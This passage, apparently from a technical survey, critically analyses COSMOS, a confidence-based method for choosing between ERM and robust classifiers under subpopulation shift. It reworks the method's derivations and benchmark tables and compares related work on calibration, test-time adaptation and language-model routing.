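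Suppose a cluster contains three photographs. The ERM model's confidences are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55, and the robust model's are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75. Without clustering, COSMOS would use the ERM model for the first photograph and the robust model for the other two. With clustering, it uses the robust model for all three, because that model's average confidence is 0.80 and the ERM model's is 0.70.

The first step is weak because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. If two equally accurate candidates each have an ECE of 3%, one from overconfidence and the other from underconfidence, their average confidence can differ by up to six points, and the selection rule would favor the overconfident one. Kumar and colleagues' calibrated ensembles avoid this by setting each model's mean confidence equal to its accuracy.

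### Why average confidence could find the right candidate

If each candidate's average confidence on a cluster equals its accuracy there, the rule picks the most accurate candidate for that cluster. This is a weaker requirement than calibration on every input. But the first step calibrates candidates only on the source data as a whole, so their average confidence may still differ from their accuracy on clusters of minority inputs.

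Chen and colleagues give a more formal derivation. They treat the subpopulation $z$ of each input as hidden and make the following assumptions:

- Each candidate is the best one for some subpopulation, and the test inputs come only from these subpopulations. Candidate $k$'s probabilities can then stand for $p(y\mid x,z_k)$.
- The label and the subpopulation are independent. On Waterbirds this fails if $z$ is the background, but it holds if $z$ records whether the background agrees with the bird, since both kinds of bird appear on the matching background equally often in training.
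- A model's own prediction, the pseudo-label $\hat y$, is a good enough substitute for the missing true label.
- All inputs in a cluster have the same distribution over subpopulations.

Under the last assumption, one list of weights $w_k$, which sum to one, describes a whole cluster. Chen and colleagues choose the weights that make the pseudo-labels most likely:

$$\max_w\ \sum_{x\in C}\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(\hat y(x)\mid x).$$

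They state that the solution puts all the weight on the candidate with the largest sum of probabilities, which gives the rule in step 4. This is correct for a single input but not always for a cluster. Suppose one candidate gives the pseudo-labels of two inputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a second candidate gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Weighting the candidates equally gives a likelihood of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, while either candidate alone gives 0.09.

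Even if each cluster must use one candidate, the likelihood multiplies probabilities, whereas COSMOS adds them. A candidate with confidences of 0.99 and 0.55 on two inputs has a higher average than one with 0.75 on both (0.77 against 0.75), but a lower product (0.54 against 0.56).

A small change repairs the argument. If the aim is to maximize the expected number of correct pseudo-labels, the logarithm disappears:

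$$\max_{w,\hat y}\ \sum_{x\in C}\sum_k w_k\,p_k(\hat y(x)\mid x).$$

This is linear in $w$, so a single candidate reaches the maximum. For that candidate, the best pseudo-labels are its own predictions and their probabilities are its confidences, which gives exactly the COSMOS rule. However, the expected number is only as reliable as the candidates' probabilities.

The second interpretation is smoothed entropy minimization, where entropy measures how spread out a candidate's probabilities are. Chen and colleagues' objective sums the entropies of the chosen candidates' predictions and adds an infinite penalty if two inputs in the same cluster get different candidates. With two labels and one input, the candidate with the lowest entropy always has the highest confidence. With more labels or inputs, the two criteria can differ, so entropy minimization motivates the rule but does not imply it.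 For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have lower entropy than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but also lower confidence.

Clustering helps in practice because averaging confidence over many inputs reduces noise. Suppose the better candidate on a cluster is more confident by 0.05 on average, and the difference varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the variation is normal and independent, comparing confidence on a single input picks the better candidate 63% of the time, and comparing averages over 50 inputs picks it 99% of the time. Averaging does not remove systematic error, so if the worse candidate is instead more confident by 0.05 on average, comparing averages over 50 inputs picks the worse one 99% of the time.

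### Picking the more confident of two classifiers equals adding their scores

With two labels and two candidates, the unclustered version of COSMOS is an ordinary ensemble. Let $s$ be the first candidate's score for label 1 minus its score for label 0, after temperature scaling, and let $t$ be the same difference for the second. Each candidate predicts label 1 if its difference is positive and label 0 if it is negative. Their confidences are

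$$\frac1{1+e^{-|s|}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac1{1+e^{-|t|}} .$$

Both increase with the absolute value, so the more confident candidate has the larger absolute difference. If $s$ and $t$ have the same sign, the candidates agree, and $s+t$ has that sign too. If the signs differ, $s+t$ takes the sign of whichever is larger in absolute value. The sign of $s+t$ therefore gives the label that the more confident candidate predicts, except when the candidates disagree and are exactly tied.

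The proof requires that there be only two candidates and two labels. With three candidates whose differences are 2, −1.5 and −1, the most confident one predicts label 1, but the differences sum to −0.5, which favors label 0. With three labels, the sum can favor a label that both candidates rank second.

The experiments fit this pattern. On MetaShift, which has two labels and two candidates, Chen and colleagues report the same average accuracy (82.56%) and standard error (0.54) for the unclustered version and the ensemble that averages raw scores. The two methods' results differ on CelebA, which has three candidates, and on MultiNLI, which has three labels.

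The Waterbirds result is less clear. Both methods average 90.36%, but their standard errors differ (0.15 and 0.11), so they cannot have made the same predictions in every run. The Waterbirds pool also includes a third candidate, LISA, whose average accuracy and regret match ERM's to two decimals, which could be a coincidence or an error in the table.

The equivalence means that confidence-based selection between an ERM model and a robust one, applied to single inputs, has the same strengths and failures as calibrated ensembles. It does badly when the spurious feature is reversed. On Waterbirds it scores 90.36%, slightly below the 90.71% of the robust JTT model alone. Any further gain has to come from clustering, which lets the other inputs in a batch influence the prediction for each one.

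### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues trained the candidates on the original source data with ERM, JTT and LISA, using the published hyperparameters. From each dataset, they then built test sets for seven mixes with between 0 and 100 percent majority examples, plus one test set for each group.

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI have the groups described earlier. In MetaShift, the training photographs show cats on sofas and beds, and dogs with cabinets and beds. The test photographs show both animals with shelves, a setting absent from training, so this is not strictly a subpopulation shift. The test mixes vary only the proportion of cats to dogs.

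Each cell gives the average accuracy over all test sets, followed by the average regret over the single groups, both in percentage points. The results are means over five runs.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.22 / 5.94 | 79.38 / 16.00 | 81.36 / 0.80 | 82.41 / 3.05 |
| JTT | 90.71 / 2.50 | 84.91 / 9.92 | 80.71 / 1.43 | not used |
| LISA | 87.22 / 5.94 | 89.88 / 6.00 | not used | 82.30 / 3.19 |
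| Average of scores | 90.36 / 2.81 | 87.15 / 7.89 | 81.98 / 0.22 | 82.56 / 2.87 |
| Average of weights | 50.00 / 43.17 | 50.00 / 45.22 | 81.58 / 0.45 | 79.57 / 5.57 |
| COSMOS, single inputs | 90.36 / 2.81 | 88.07 / 7.03 | 81.93 / 0.26 | 82.56 / 2.87 |
| COSMOS, clusters | 91.72 / 0.74 | 90.96 / 1.50 | 81.62 / 0.58 | 83.78 / 1.49 |

On the three image datasets, clustering raises accuracy by 1.2 to 2.9 points over selection on single inputs, and COSMOS with clusters has the best accuracy and regret in the table. On MultiNLI, it is 0.3 points worse than selection on single inputs, which is about the size of the standard error. Chen and colleagues say this is because the text clusters do not group inputs from the same subpopulation. There is also little to gain on MultiNLI, because ERM alone has a regret of only 0.8.

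Averaging weights fails on Waterbirds and CelebA. The averaged network scores exactly 50% in every run, as a network would if it gave every image the same label. The candidates all started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, so a shared starting point was not enough to make their weights compatible. COSMOS can combine these networks, and even ones with different architectures, because it never mixes their weights.

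Chen and colleagues report that COSMOS has 2–5% lower average regret than robust classifiers alone or other ways of combining models, but the table only partly supports this. Compared with the best robust candidate, COSMOS lowers average regret by 1.8 points on Waterbirds, 4.5 on CelebA, 1.7 on MetaShift and 0.9 on MultiNLI. Compared with averaging scores, it lowers regret by 2.1, 6.4 and 1.4 points on the three image datasets but raises it by 0.4 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy on the image datasets is 1.0 to 1.2 points higher than that of the best method that does not use COSMOS.

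### The advantage of test sets with one group

The benefit is larger in regret than in accuracy partly because Chen and colleagues calculate regret on test sets that each contain a single group. Every cluster then contains only that group, however K-means divides the inputs. Averaging over a cluster can therefore only reduce noise, and it never results in one candidate being used for a mixture of majority and minority inputs. A real test set can contain several groups, and its clusters may not match them.

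The published figures allow an estimate of the effect. JTT's four group accuracies on Waterbirds average 90.67%. Adding its average regret of 2.50 gives 93.17%, the average accuracy of the best candidate for each group. COSMOS with clusters has a regret of 0.74, so it averages 92.4% on the single groups. Its average over all eleven test sets is 91.72%, so its average on the seven mixtures must be about 91.3%.

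A fixed classifier would have nearly the same average accuracy on the single groups and on the mixtures, since its answer to an input does not depend on the rest of the test set. COSMOS is therefore about 1.8 points more accurate than JTT on the single groups, but only about 0.6 points more accurate on the mixtures. Even the 0.6-point lead includes the mixtures with 0 and 100 percent majority examples, where, as in the single groups, no cluster contains both majority and minority examples.

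The same calculation applies to Chen and colleagues' experiment with different cluster sizes. The last two columns below are calculated from their Waterbirds figures, with equal weight given to all eleven test sets.

| Average cluster size | Accuracy, all test sets | Regret | Accuracy, single groups | Accuracy, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.36 | 2.81 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| 5 | 91.55 | 1.48 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
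| 10 | 91.65 | 1.60 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 20 | 91.97 | 0.66 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| 50 | 91.72 | 0.74 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| 100 | 91.98 | 0.39 | 92.8 | 91.5 |
| 500 | 91.78 | 0.82 | 92.4 | 91.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the exact cluster size matters little, with small dips at the extremes. For mixtures, clusters of five provide nearly all the benefit. Larger clusters mainly raise accuracy on the single groups, where they carry no risk. The untuned default of 50 looks better on regret than a size of 10 but does no better on mixtures.

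The gap seems to be larger on CelebA, where COSMOS with clusters scores an estimated 94% or so on the single groups and 89% on the mixtures. This estimate is rougher because it is made without the individual group accuracies. LISA alone averages 89.9% over all the test sets, so COSMOS may not improve on the best single candidate on mixed CelebA data. There is no such gap on MultiNLI and almost none on MetaShift.

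In these datasets, a test set drawn from a single group also has only one correct label. On a set that contains only dogs, a candidate that over-predicts "dog" scores well, and a rule that picks it has low regret. This is useful if the deployed data might contain only dogs, but it is different from identifying which spurious feature to trust.

The gains on mixtures are still real. In Chen and colleagues' plots of accuracy against the majority share, COSMOS with clusters beats every individual candidate on some mixtures because it uses different candidates for different inputs.

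### Choosing hyperparameters without target labels

COSMOS can also pick one model for a whole test set. Chen and colleagues took six JTT models trained on Waterbirds with different learning rates and weight decays (a penalty on large weights). For each test set, they counted how many inputs COSMOS assigned to each model. The model with the most inputs had the highest, or nearly the highest, accuracy on that test set.

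This would be useful because JTT otherwise needs group labels for tuning, but the evidence covers only six models of one type on one dataset. Confidences may also be more comparable between models trained by the same method than between an ERM model and a robust one.

*Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) pursues the same goal more directly, for cases where label proportions change. Its method trains and stores one classifier per hyperparameter setting. For each batch of unlabeled data, it predicts every classifier's accuracy and uses the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

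Chen and colleagues also presented COSMOS at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on distribution shifts. The workshop paper's title has "in Spurious Settings" in place of "for Subpopulation Shifts", and the paper repeats the claim about regret. Nobody else appears to have published a replication of the four-dataset experiment. The best evidence on whether confidence-based selection works elsewhere comes from language models.

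### Comparing confidence across language models

Different language models can have very different confidence scales. *PICE* (2025), which describes a system for sharing work between cloud and local models, discusses using perplexity to choose among answers. Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words of a text. Llama3-8B had higher perplexity than Qwen2.5-7B on every query, regardless of the quality of the answers, so choosing the answer with the lower perplexity would always have selected Qwen's.

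*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) selects among time-series encoders by dividing each one's uncertainty on the new data by a baseline, its uncertainty on its own source data. A ratio above one means the encoder is less certain than on its source data. The method needs no target labels and only one stored number per encoder, but it makes one decision for a whole dataset, so it cannot distinguish groups within it.

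Confidence scales can differ even within one model. In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) ran each of seven language models in three ways: normally, with some layers skipped or repeated, and with a written chain of reasoning. They then took the answer with the highest confidence. On multiple-choice questions from 49 subjects, this method's accuracy averaged 69.6%, compared with 66.0% for the normal run and 69.2% for reasoning. A perfect selection rule would have reached 81.6%.

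Choosing the most confident answer beat each of the three ways of running the model on four of the seven models. On Llama-3.1 it scored only 52.4%, against 62.9% for reasoning alone, because the three ways had mismatched confidence scales. It also lost slightly on two Gemma models, whose confidences were nearly all close to 0.997. Using reasoning by default, and switching only when another answer was more confident by a set margin, raised the average to 71.2%. The margin was fitted on labeled questions from other subjects, which COSMOS does not use.

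### Ranking inputs is easier than ranking candidates

Selection depends on confidence predicting which candidate is right on a given input, but confidence may predict only which inputs are easy. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions, each with ten answers. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten have a certainty of one. Only one answer to the second is correct, and all ten have a certainty of zero, so certainty can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to either question.

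The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.9 for all twenty answers together, but only 0.5 within each question, which is no better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues measured a similar gap for five language models on mathematics and science questions. Their best-performing score ranked questions by difficulty correctly 74% of the time, but ranked a correct answer above a wrong one to the same question only 61.5% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, the latter figure was 53%. Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always or never answers correctly, and excluding them lowers the 74% to 67%.

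*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies selection by confidence in a system where several copies of a language model each propose an answer and state their confidence. The most confident copy speaks next. The table compares this rule with choosing a random valid answer.

| Model and task | AUROC, all answers | Random choice (%) | Most confident (%) |
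|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 0.72 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 0.64 | 56.9 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.54 | 45.5 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.44 | 47.4 | 36.2 |

In the second row, confidence separated correct from wrong answers fairly well overall, yet selecting by confidence was worse than choosing at random. In the first row, only 1,184 of 11,122 decisions involved both a correct and a wrong answer, so the choice rarely mattered.

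Jiang and colleagues also recalibrated the stated confidences, which cut the ECE on gpt-oss mathematics from 27.8% to 0.8% but left the AUROC at 0.72. AUROC depends on the order of the confidences, which a single calibration curve that never decreases cannot reverse. COSMOS, by contrast, gives each candidate its own temperature, so scaling can change which candidate is selected. But temperature scaling preserves the order of a two-label classifier's own confidences, so it cannot make them informative about which inputs that classifier gets right.

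### Votes, labels and agreement in place of the highest confidence

When one language model produces many answers to a question, a majority vote usually works better than picking the most confident answer. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured confidence by how far the model's word probabilities are from uniform. Over four sets of mathematics and programming questions, the most confident answer was correct 52.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a majority vote and 46.0% for a single answer built from the most probable words.

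A combination did slightly better than either. Kang and colleagues ranked the $N$ answers by confidence and gave the answer with rank $r$

$$v(r)=(N-r+1)^p$$

votes. With $p=0$ this is a majority vote, and as $p$ grows the most confident answer dominates. The best fixed setting, $p=1.2$, reached 56.5%. Zhou and colleagues found a gain of similar modest size with 256 answers per question. Weighting votes by certainty near the end of each answer raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.7%.

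These votes rely on many samples whose mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. When there are only two labels and one ERM model and one robust model predict different ones, a majority vote is tied. COSMOS gets more evidence by pooling many inputs rather than many answers to the same input.

*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) also pools inputs, but it selects models by their error on labeled data rather than by confidence. It groups unlabeled prompts into K-means clusters, measures each language model's error in every cluster on a labeled validation set, and sends a new prompt to the model with the lowest cost-adjusted error in its cluster. If a cluster contains both majority and minority inputs, a model's measured error there depends on their proportions in the validation data, which may differ at test time.

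*Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing* (2025) still selects by uncertainty, but trains a small router to predict from the question alone which of two models will be less uncertain. For each training question, it samples several answers from each model, groups answers with the same meaning, and prefers the model whose answers are less spread across meanings. After training, only the chosen model has to run, which takes less compute than COSMOS. Flaws in the uncertainty scores carry over to the router, which can learn to prefer a model that repeats the same mistake because its answers have low spread.

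*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability of each of nine small language models from the pattern of their agreements on unlabeled questions. The method alternates between inferring the likely true answers from the current reliability estimates and updating the estimates from those answers. A blend weighted by these estimates scored 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and 71.4% for a blend with equal weights. Smoothie-Local, a label-free method that estimates each model's quality from nearby inputs, scored 64.2% on the same questions, while the version that uses one estimate per model for all inputs scored 66.3%.

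This approach is hard to apply to a pair made up of a shortcut classifier and a robust one. Agreement between models is guaranteed to determine their reliability only when there are at least three models, at least three possible answers, and errors that are independent given the true answer. The approach also gives each model a single reliability for all inputs, but a shortcut classifier needs different weights on majority and minority inputs. COSMOS tries to provide these different weights through its clusters.

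## When confidence picks the wrong classifier

COSMOS works only if the candidate that is more confident on a cluster is also more accurate there. Calibration on source data does not guarantee this. On several benchmarks, confidence is least reliable on the minority groups, where picking the wrong candidate lowers accuracy the most.

### Calibrated on source data and still wrong

In the Waterbirds example, the ERM model is right on 98% of majority inputs and 76.5% of minority inputs, and the robust classifier on 94.2% and 87.2%. If 95% of the source data are majority examples, their overall accuracies are about 97% and 94%. Suppose the ERM model gives every input a confidence of 0.97 and the robust classifier gives every input 0.94. Both are calibrated on the source data, so COSMOS's calibration step leaves them unchanged, and the rule selects the ERM model every time. Clustering does not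 help, because averaging each classifier's confidence within a cluster gives the same constant. The ERM model is the right choice at the source mix, but the robust classifier is more accurate at an even mix.

Let $a_k(g)$ be the accuracy of candidate $k$ on group $g$ and $c_k(g)$ its mean confidence there. The rule picks the robust classifier for a cluster from group $g$ only if

$$a_{\text{rob}}(g)-a_{\text{ERM}}(g)\;>\;\bigl[c_{\text{ERM}}(g)-a_{\text{ERM}}(g)\bigr]-\bigl[c_{\text{rob}}(g)-a_{\text{rob}}(g)\bigr].$$

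The left side is how much more accurate the robust classifier is, and the right side is how much more overconfident the ERM model is. On minority inputs, the robust classifier is 10.7 points more accurate, but the ERM model is overconfident by 20.5 points and the robust classifier by 6.8, a difference of 13.7.

If both candidates were calibrated within each group, the right side would be zero and the rule would always pick the better one. Here the rule only needs the ERM model's mean confidence on minority inputs to fall below 0.94, which is a weaker condition than calibration because the model's accuracy on those inputs is 76.5%.

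Source data give little evidence of whether this happens. Minority inputs make up only 5% of them, so lowering the ERM model's confidence on those inputs from 0.97 to 0.77 lowers its overall mean confidence by one percentage point, which is less than ordinary calibration error. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023), a network tested on the Waterbirds training mix had an ECE of 3.4%, and an ensemble had 3.1%.

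Constant confidence is an extreme case, but the problem remains even when every probability is correct. For the blurred bird on water, a perfect classifier for the training mix is 86% confident in "waterbird", and a shape-only classifier is 75% confident in "landbird". The rule picks the first classifier, although the second classifier's answer is more likely to be correct at an even mix.

### How strongly the shortcut classifier relies on the background

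A simple model shows when confidence does fall enough. Suppose the background moves the ERM model's score difference by $b$ toward its usual bird, and the bird's shape moves it by $s$ toward the correct one. The robust classifier uses only shape and favors the correct label by $r$. On majority images the ERM model's score difference is $b+s$. On minority images the two kinds of evidence conflict, and if $b>s$ the ERM model is wrong with a score difference of $b-s$. The rule still follows it if $b-s>r$, that is, if

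$$b>s+r .$$

With $s=r=2$ and $b=3$, the ERM model's confidence is 0.99 on majority images and 0.73 on minority images. The robust classifier's confidence is 0.88 on both, so the rule picks the right classifier for each group. With $b=5$, the ERM model's confidence on minority images rises to 0.95 and the rule picks the wrong classifier. Confidence-based selection therefore works best when the shortcut classifier also relies substantially on the core feature. If it uses only the background, its confidence doesn't fall on minority images.

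### Confidence measured group by group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether more confident predictions are more accurate within each group. They let a classifier answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, then raised the threshold. On all five of their datasets, this made ERM models more accurate on average. In the worst group, the results varied:

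- On CelebA, accuracy fell as the threshold rose, so the more confident predictions were more often wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only the more confident half of all inputs. In the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%.

A theorem by Jones and colleagues partly explains this. It uses a signed confidence for each prediction, positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. If these values have a symmetric distribution of a common type, which includes the normal distribution, raising the threshold increases accuracy when the classifier is right more than half the time and decreases it when it is right less than half the time. For example, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy falls from 40% with no threshold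 to 32% at a threshold of 1. With a mean of +0.25, it rises from 60% to 68%. The ERM model for CelebA was right on less than half of the worst group.

Even where confidence helps the worst group, it usually helps other groups more. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives as many correct answers and as many incorrect answers as the real one, but spreads them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. To match the random spread, a classifier must have many nearly undecided predictions in the worst group. If its error rate is 24% in that group and 3% elsewhere, such predictions must be at least eight times as common in that group as elsewhere.

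Group DRO largely removed the problem. The worst group's distribution of signed confidence became similar to the average one, and higher thresholds consistently raised worst-group accuracy. COSMOS may therefore be comparing an ERM model's unreliable confidence with a robust model's fairly reliable confidence. However, these experiments tested how well confidence ranks inputs for a single classifier, while COSMOS compares average confidence across classifiers. An ERM model whose confidence ranks minority inputs badly could still have low enough average confidence on them for the rule to work.

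### Calibrating each group separately

If a single calibration for all the data hides errors on minority groups, the obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) tests this for *conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of labels meant to contain the true one at a stated rate, here 90%. The method scores how poorly each label fits an input and keeps the labels that score below a threshold set on held-out data.

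With one threshold for all groups, an ERM classifier on CLIP features covered the true label for 89% of Waterbirds test images but for only 51% of the worst group. Using a separate threshold for each group raised worst-group coverage to 85% without retraining. Across four feature extractors and two datasets, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds.

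A group is defined partly by the true label, which is unknown at test time, so the method tests each possible label in turn. For a photograph on land, it compares "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land and "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land. Only the background must be known, and a simple classifier can predict it. With predicted backgrounds, or predicted gender on CelebA, worst-group coverage stayed within two points of the original in 30 of 34 cases. Octadion and colleagues advise against using predicted gender in decisions about individuals.

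The test mix does not affect these thresholds, because each depends only on the inputs within a group. But the thresholds do not determine which classifier to use. On CLIP features, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, and a set that contains both "waterbird" and "landbird" leaves the choice open.

Calibrating probabilities separately for each background is more fragile, because the share of each label within a background can change. If waterbirds drop from 95% to 50% of the water photographs, the correct log-odds of "waterbird" on water fall by $\log 19\approx 2.9$ under Bayes' rule. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports this effect for demographic groups. When the share of positive labels within groups shifted at deployment, the calibration gap between groups grew for every method tested, including ERM. Correcting the probabilities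 would require knowing the new shares, and therefore the test mix.

### Adapting on confident predictions can make a model worse

A more direct test comes from *test-time adaptation*, which updates a trained model on unlabeled test inputs. Tent introduced a common approach, which makes the model's predictions more confident by lowering their entropy. Two later methods, EATA and SAR, use only inputs whose predictions already have low entropy, assuming the model is probably right about them.

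*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tests this assumption on Waterbirds by training a network on the usual 95% mix and adapting it on test images in which the background no longer predicts the bird. Within the worst group, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps showed that the network focused mainly on the bird in confident correct predictions and more on the background in confident wrong ones.

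The table gives accuracy in percent. In the colored-digit test, color matches the label in 80% of training images but only 10% of test images.

| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Colored digits, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 83.2 | 64.9 | 20.1 |
| Tent | 83.0 | 54.1 | 9.8 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 52.4 | 18.0 |
| SAR | 82.6 | 53.4 | 12.4 |
| DeYO | 87.4 | 73.9 | 67.4 |

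Tent, EATA and SAR barely change average accuracy on Waterbirds but lower worst-group accuracy by 11 to 13 points. EATA and SAR, which use only confident inputs, do slightly worse on the worst group than Tent, which uses every input.

A linear classifier with one weight for the bird and one for the background shows why. Suppose it misclassifies a landbird on water because of the background. Making that prediction more confident lowers the bird's weight by some amount $C$ and raises the background's weight by $C$. This shrinks the gap between the two classes' average scores by $4C(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of majority inputs in the test set, so the classes become harder to separate at any mix that contains minority inputs. The classifier also becomes more likely to misclassify the next landbird on water.

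### Checking whether the prediction depends on shape

DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), the method proposed in the same study, adds a second score. It cuts the image into a four-by-four grid and shuffles the pieces, which destroys the object's shape but keeps local colors and textures. It then measures how much the probability of the originally predicted label $\hat y$ falls:

$$\mathrm{PLPD}(x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{\text{shuffled}}).$$

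PLPD stands for pseudo-label probability difference. If disrupting the bird's shape lowers the probability of "waterbird" only from 0.98 to 0.95, the prediction barely depends on shape and is suspect, whereas a fall to 0.40 indicates that it does depend on shape. DeYO adapts only on inputs with low entropy and high PLPD, and gives more weight to those that score best on both.

To compare the scores, the study ranked worst-group images by each one and measured the error rate among the most trusted images, averaged over all cut-offs. A random ranking would give about 35%, the group's overall error rate. Ranking by entropy gave 56.3%, which is worse than random. Ranking by PLPD gave 14.8% with shuffled pieces and 13.8% with the center of the image covered, which works well here because the birds are centered. With changes that left the bird's shape intact, PLPD gave 35.6%, about the same as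 a random ranking.

Adding the entropy filter to PLPD selection lowered worst-group accuracy after adaptation. It fell from 66.6% to 62.6% when the selected inputs had equal weights, and from 76.0% to 73.1% with DeYO's weighting.

PLPD requires knowing that shape is the core feature, so it is less general than confidence. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that classifying some images depends on texture or fine detail, and a filter like PLPD may then keep unreliable inputs. It also criticizes DeYO for using only 14% of the images in a set of corrupted photographs, when 25–30% have low entropy. DeYO adapts one model rather than choosing between two, but the PLPD check could also reject a confident shortcut classifier whose prediction does not depend on the object.

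Confidence can remain useful under other shifts. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026) tested a detector of fake news videos on new topics and found that it made errors more often when its predictions had higher entropy, as adaptation methods assume. A new topic can make familiar cues less informative without making them misleading.

### Disagreement and other uncertainty measures

Several networks may disagree on an input even when each is confident. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) measures this disagreement on digits with artificial shortcuts. When color matched the label perfectly in training, the networks were fully confident but disagreed on nearly all test images. Such widespread disagreement is a useful sign that something is wrong, but it can't separate good predictions from bad ones. With a weaker shortcut, the uncertainty estimates looked much like those with no shortcut. Disagreement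 also can't reveal the problem when all the networks learn the same shortcut, as the independently trained Waterbirds networks described earlier seem to have done.

Jones and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and measures how much its predictions vary. The results by group were similar to those for ordinary confidence.

Distance to the training data should detect new kinds of input, such as scans from a new machine, but under subpopulation shift every group already occurs in training. A waterbird on land may be in a sparse region of the feature space, but if the network's features mostly describe the background, it will be close to many landbirds.

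*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) examines the related problem of choosing among a vision-language model's predictions from several views of one image. The paper advises against using confidence to decide which view to trust, though it stresses that confidence still carries some information overall. It proposes using the area of each crop instead, which needs no labels.

### Testing adaptive weights before using them

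Adaptive weights can make results worse, so a method could first check whether they are trustworthy and use fixed weights if they aren't. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) does this for a language model with a known shortcut. One task is to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the shortcut. A second model rewrites each biography with the gender changed, and the method averages the classifier's predictions over the versions.

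Equal weights in this average can favor the right label but understate the evidence for it. Suppose a biography's job description alone makes "attorney" 75% likely, and that in training 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women. The classifier then gives "attorney" a probability of 0.98 for the male version of the biography and 0.14 for the female one. Equal weights give an average of 0.56. The correct weights are the probabilities of each gender in training given the job description, here 0.725 and 0.275, which give 0.75. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights always ranks inputs in the best possible order, although the probabilities are generally off.

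The correct weights depend on the training data, so the adaptive version estimates them from how probable the language model finds each version of the text. Select-CTTA uses these weights only if a batch of unlabeled inputs passes three tests:

1. **Shortcut strength.** Changing the shortcut must move the classifier's log-odds by at least 0.5 on average. If it moves them less, equal weights are already nearly optimal.
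2. **Weight collapse.** No shortcut value may have a median weight above 0.8. Such a pattern can mean that the rewriting model simply produces more natural text for one value.
3. **Alignment.** If the classifier associates men with "attorney", the male version should get more weight when the job description also suggests an attorney. The rank correlation between the two must be at least 0.5.

If any test fails, the method uses equal weights. Matton and colleagues tried it on six language models fine-tuned with a 95% shortcut and tested with the shortcut reversed. In their second task, the models judge whether a mathematical solution is correct, and the shortcut is a user's stated opinion. Each cell gives the AUROC for telling the two labels apart, followed by ECE in percent.

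| | Math, trained on all text | Math, trained on labels only | Occupation, trained on all text | Occupation, trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.062 / 89.4 | 0.077 / 89.3 | 0.271 / 57.2 | 0.378 / 50.6 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 / 15.3 | 0.676 / 15.5 | 0.913 / 17.6 | 0.945 / 15.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.745 / 14.1 | 0.654 / 31.5 | 0.930 / 5.1 | 0.814 / 22.9 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 / 15.2 | 0.676 / 15.5 | 0.930 / 5.1 | 0.945 / 15.1 |
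| Trained on balanced data | 0.688 / 13.2 | 0.791 / 6.6 | 0.938 / 6.7 | 0.945 / 7.8 |

Adaptive weights were better when the model had learned to predict the whole text, because its estimates of a text's probability then reflect the training data, but worse when it had learned to predict only the labels. Select-CTTA usually made the right choice without information about how the model was trained. Using the method requires knowing the shortcut and its possible values, and having a way to rewrite inputs accordingly.

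The collapse test would also flag the calibrated-but-wrong example above, because COSMOS assigns every input to the ERM model. A flag does not prove an error, since the ERM model is better for most inputs when the test data resemble the source. Falling back to equal weights is a bigger problem. Equal weights are safe in Select-CTTA because every average includes all values of the shortcut. Averaging the scores of an ERM model and a robust one lacks this protection, and with two labels it gives the same answers as picking the more confident model. For classifiers, the robust model alone is the safer fallback.

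### Language models that are confident because of a shortcut

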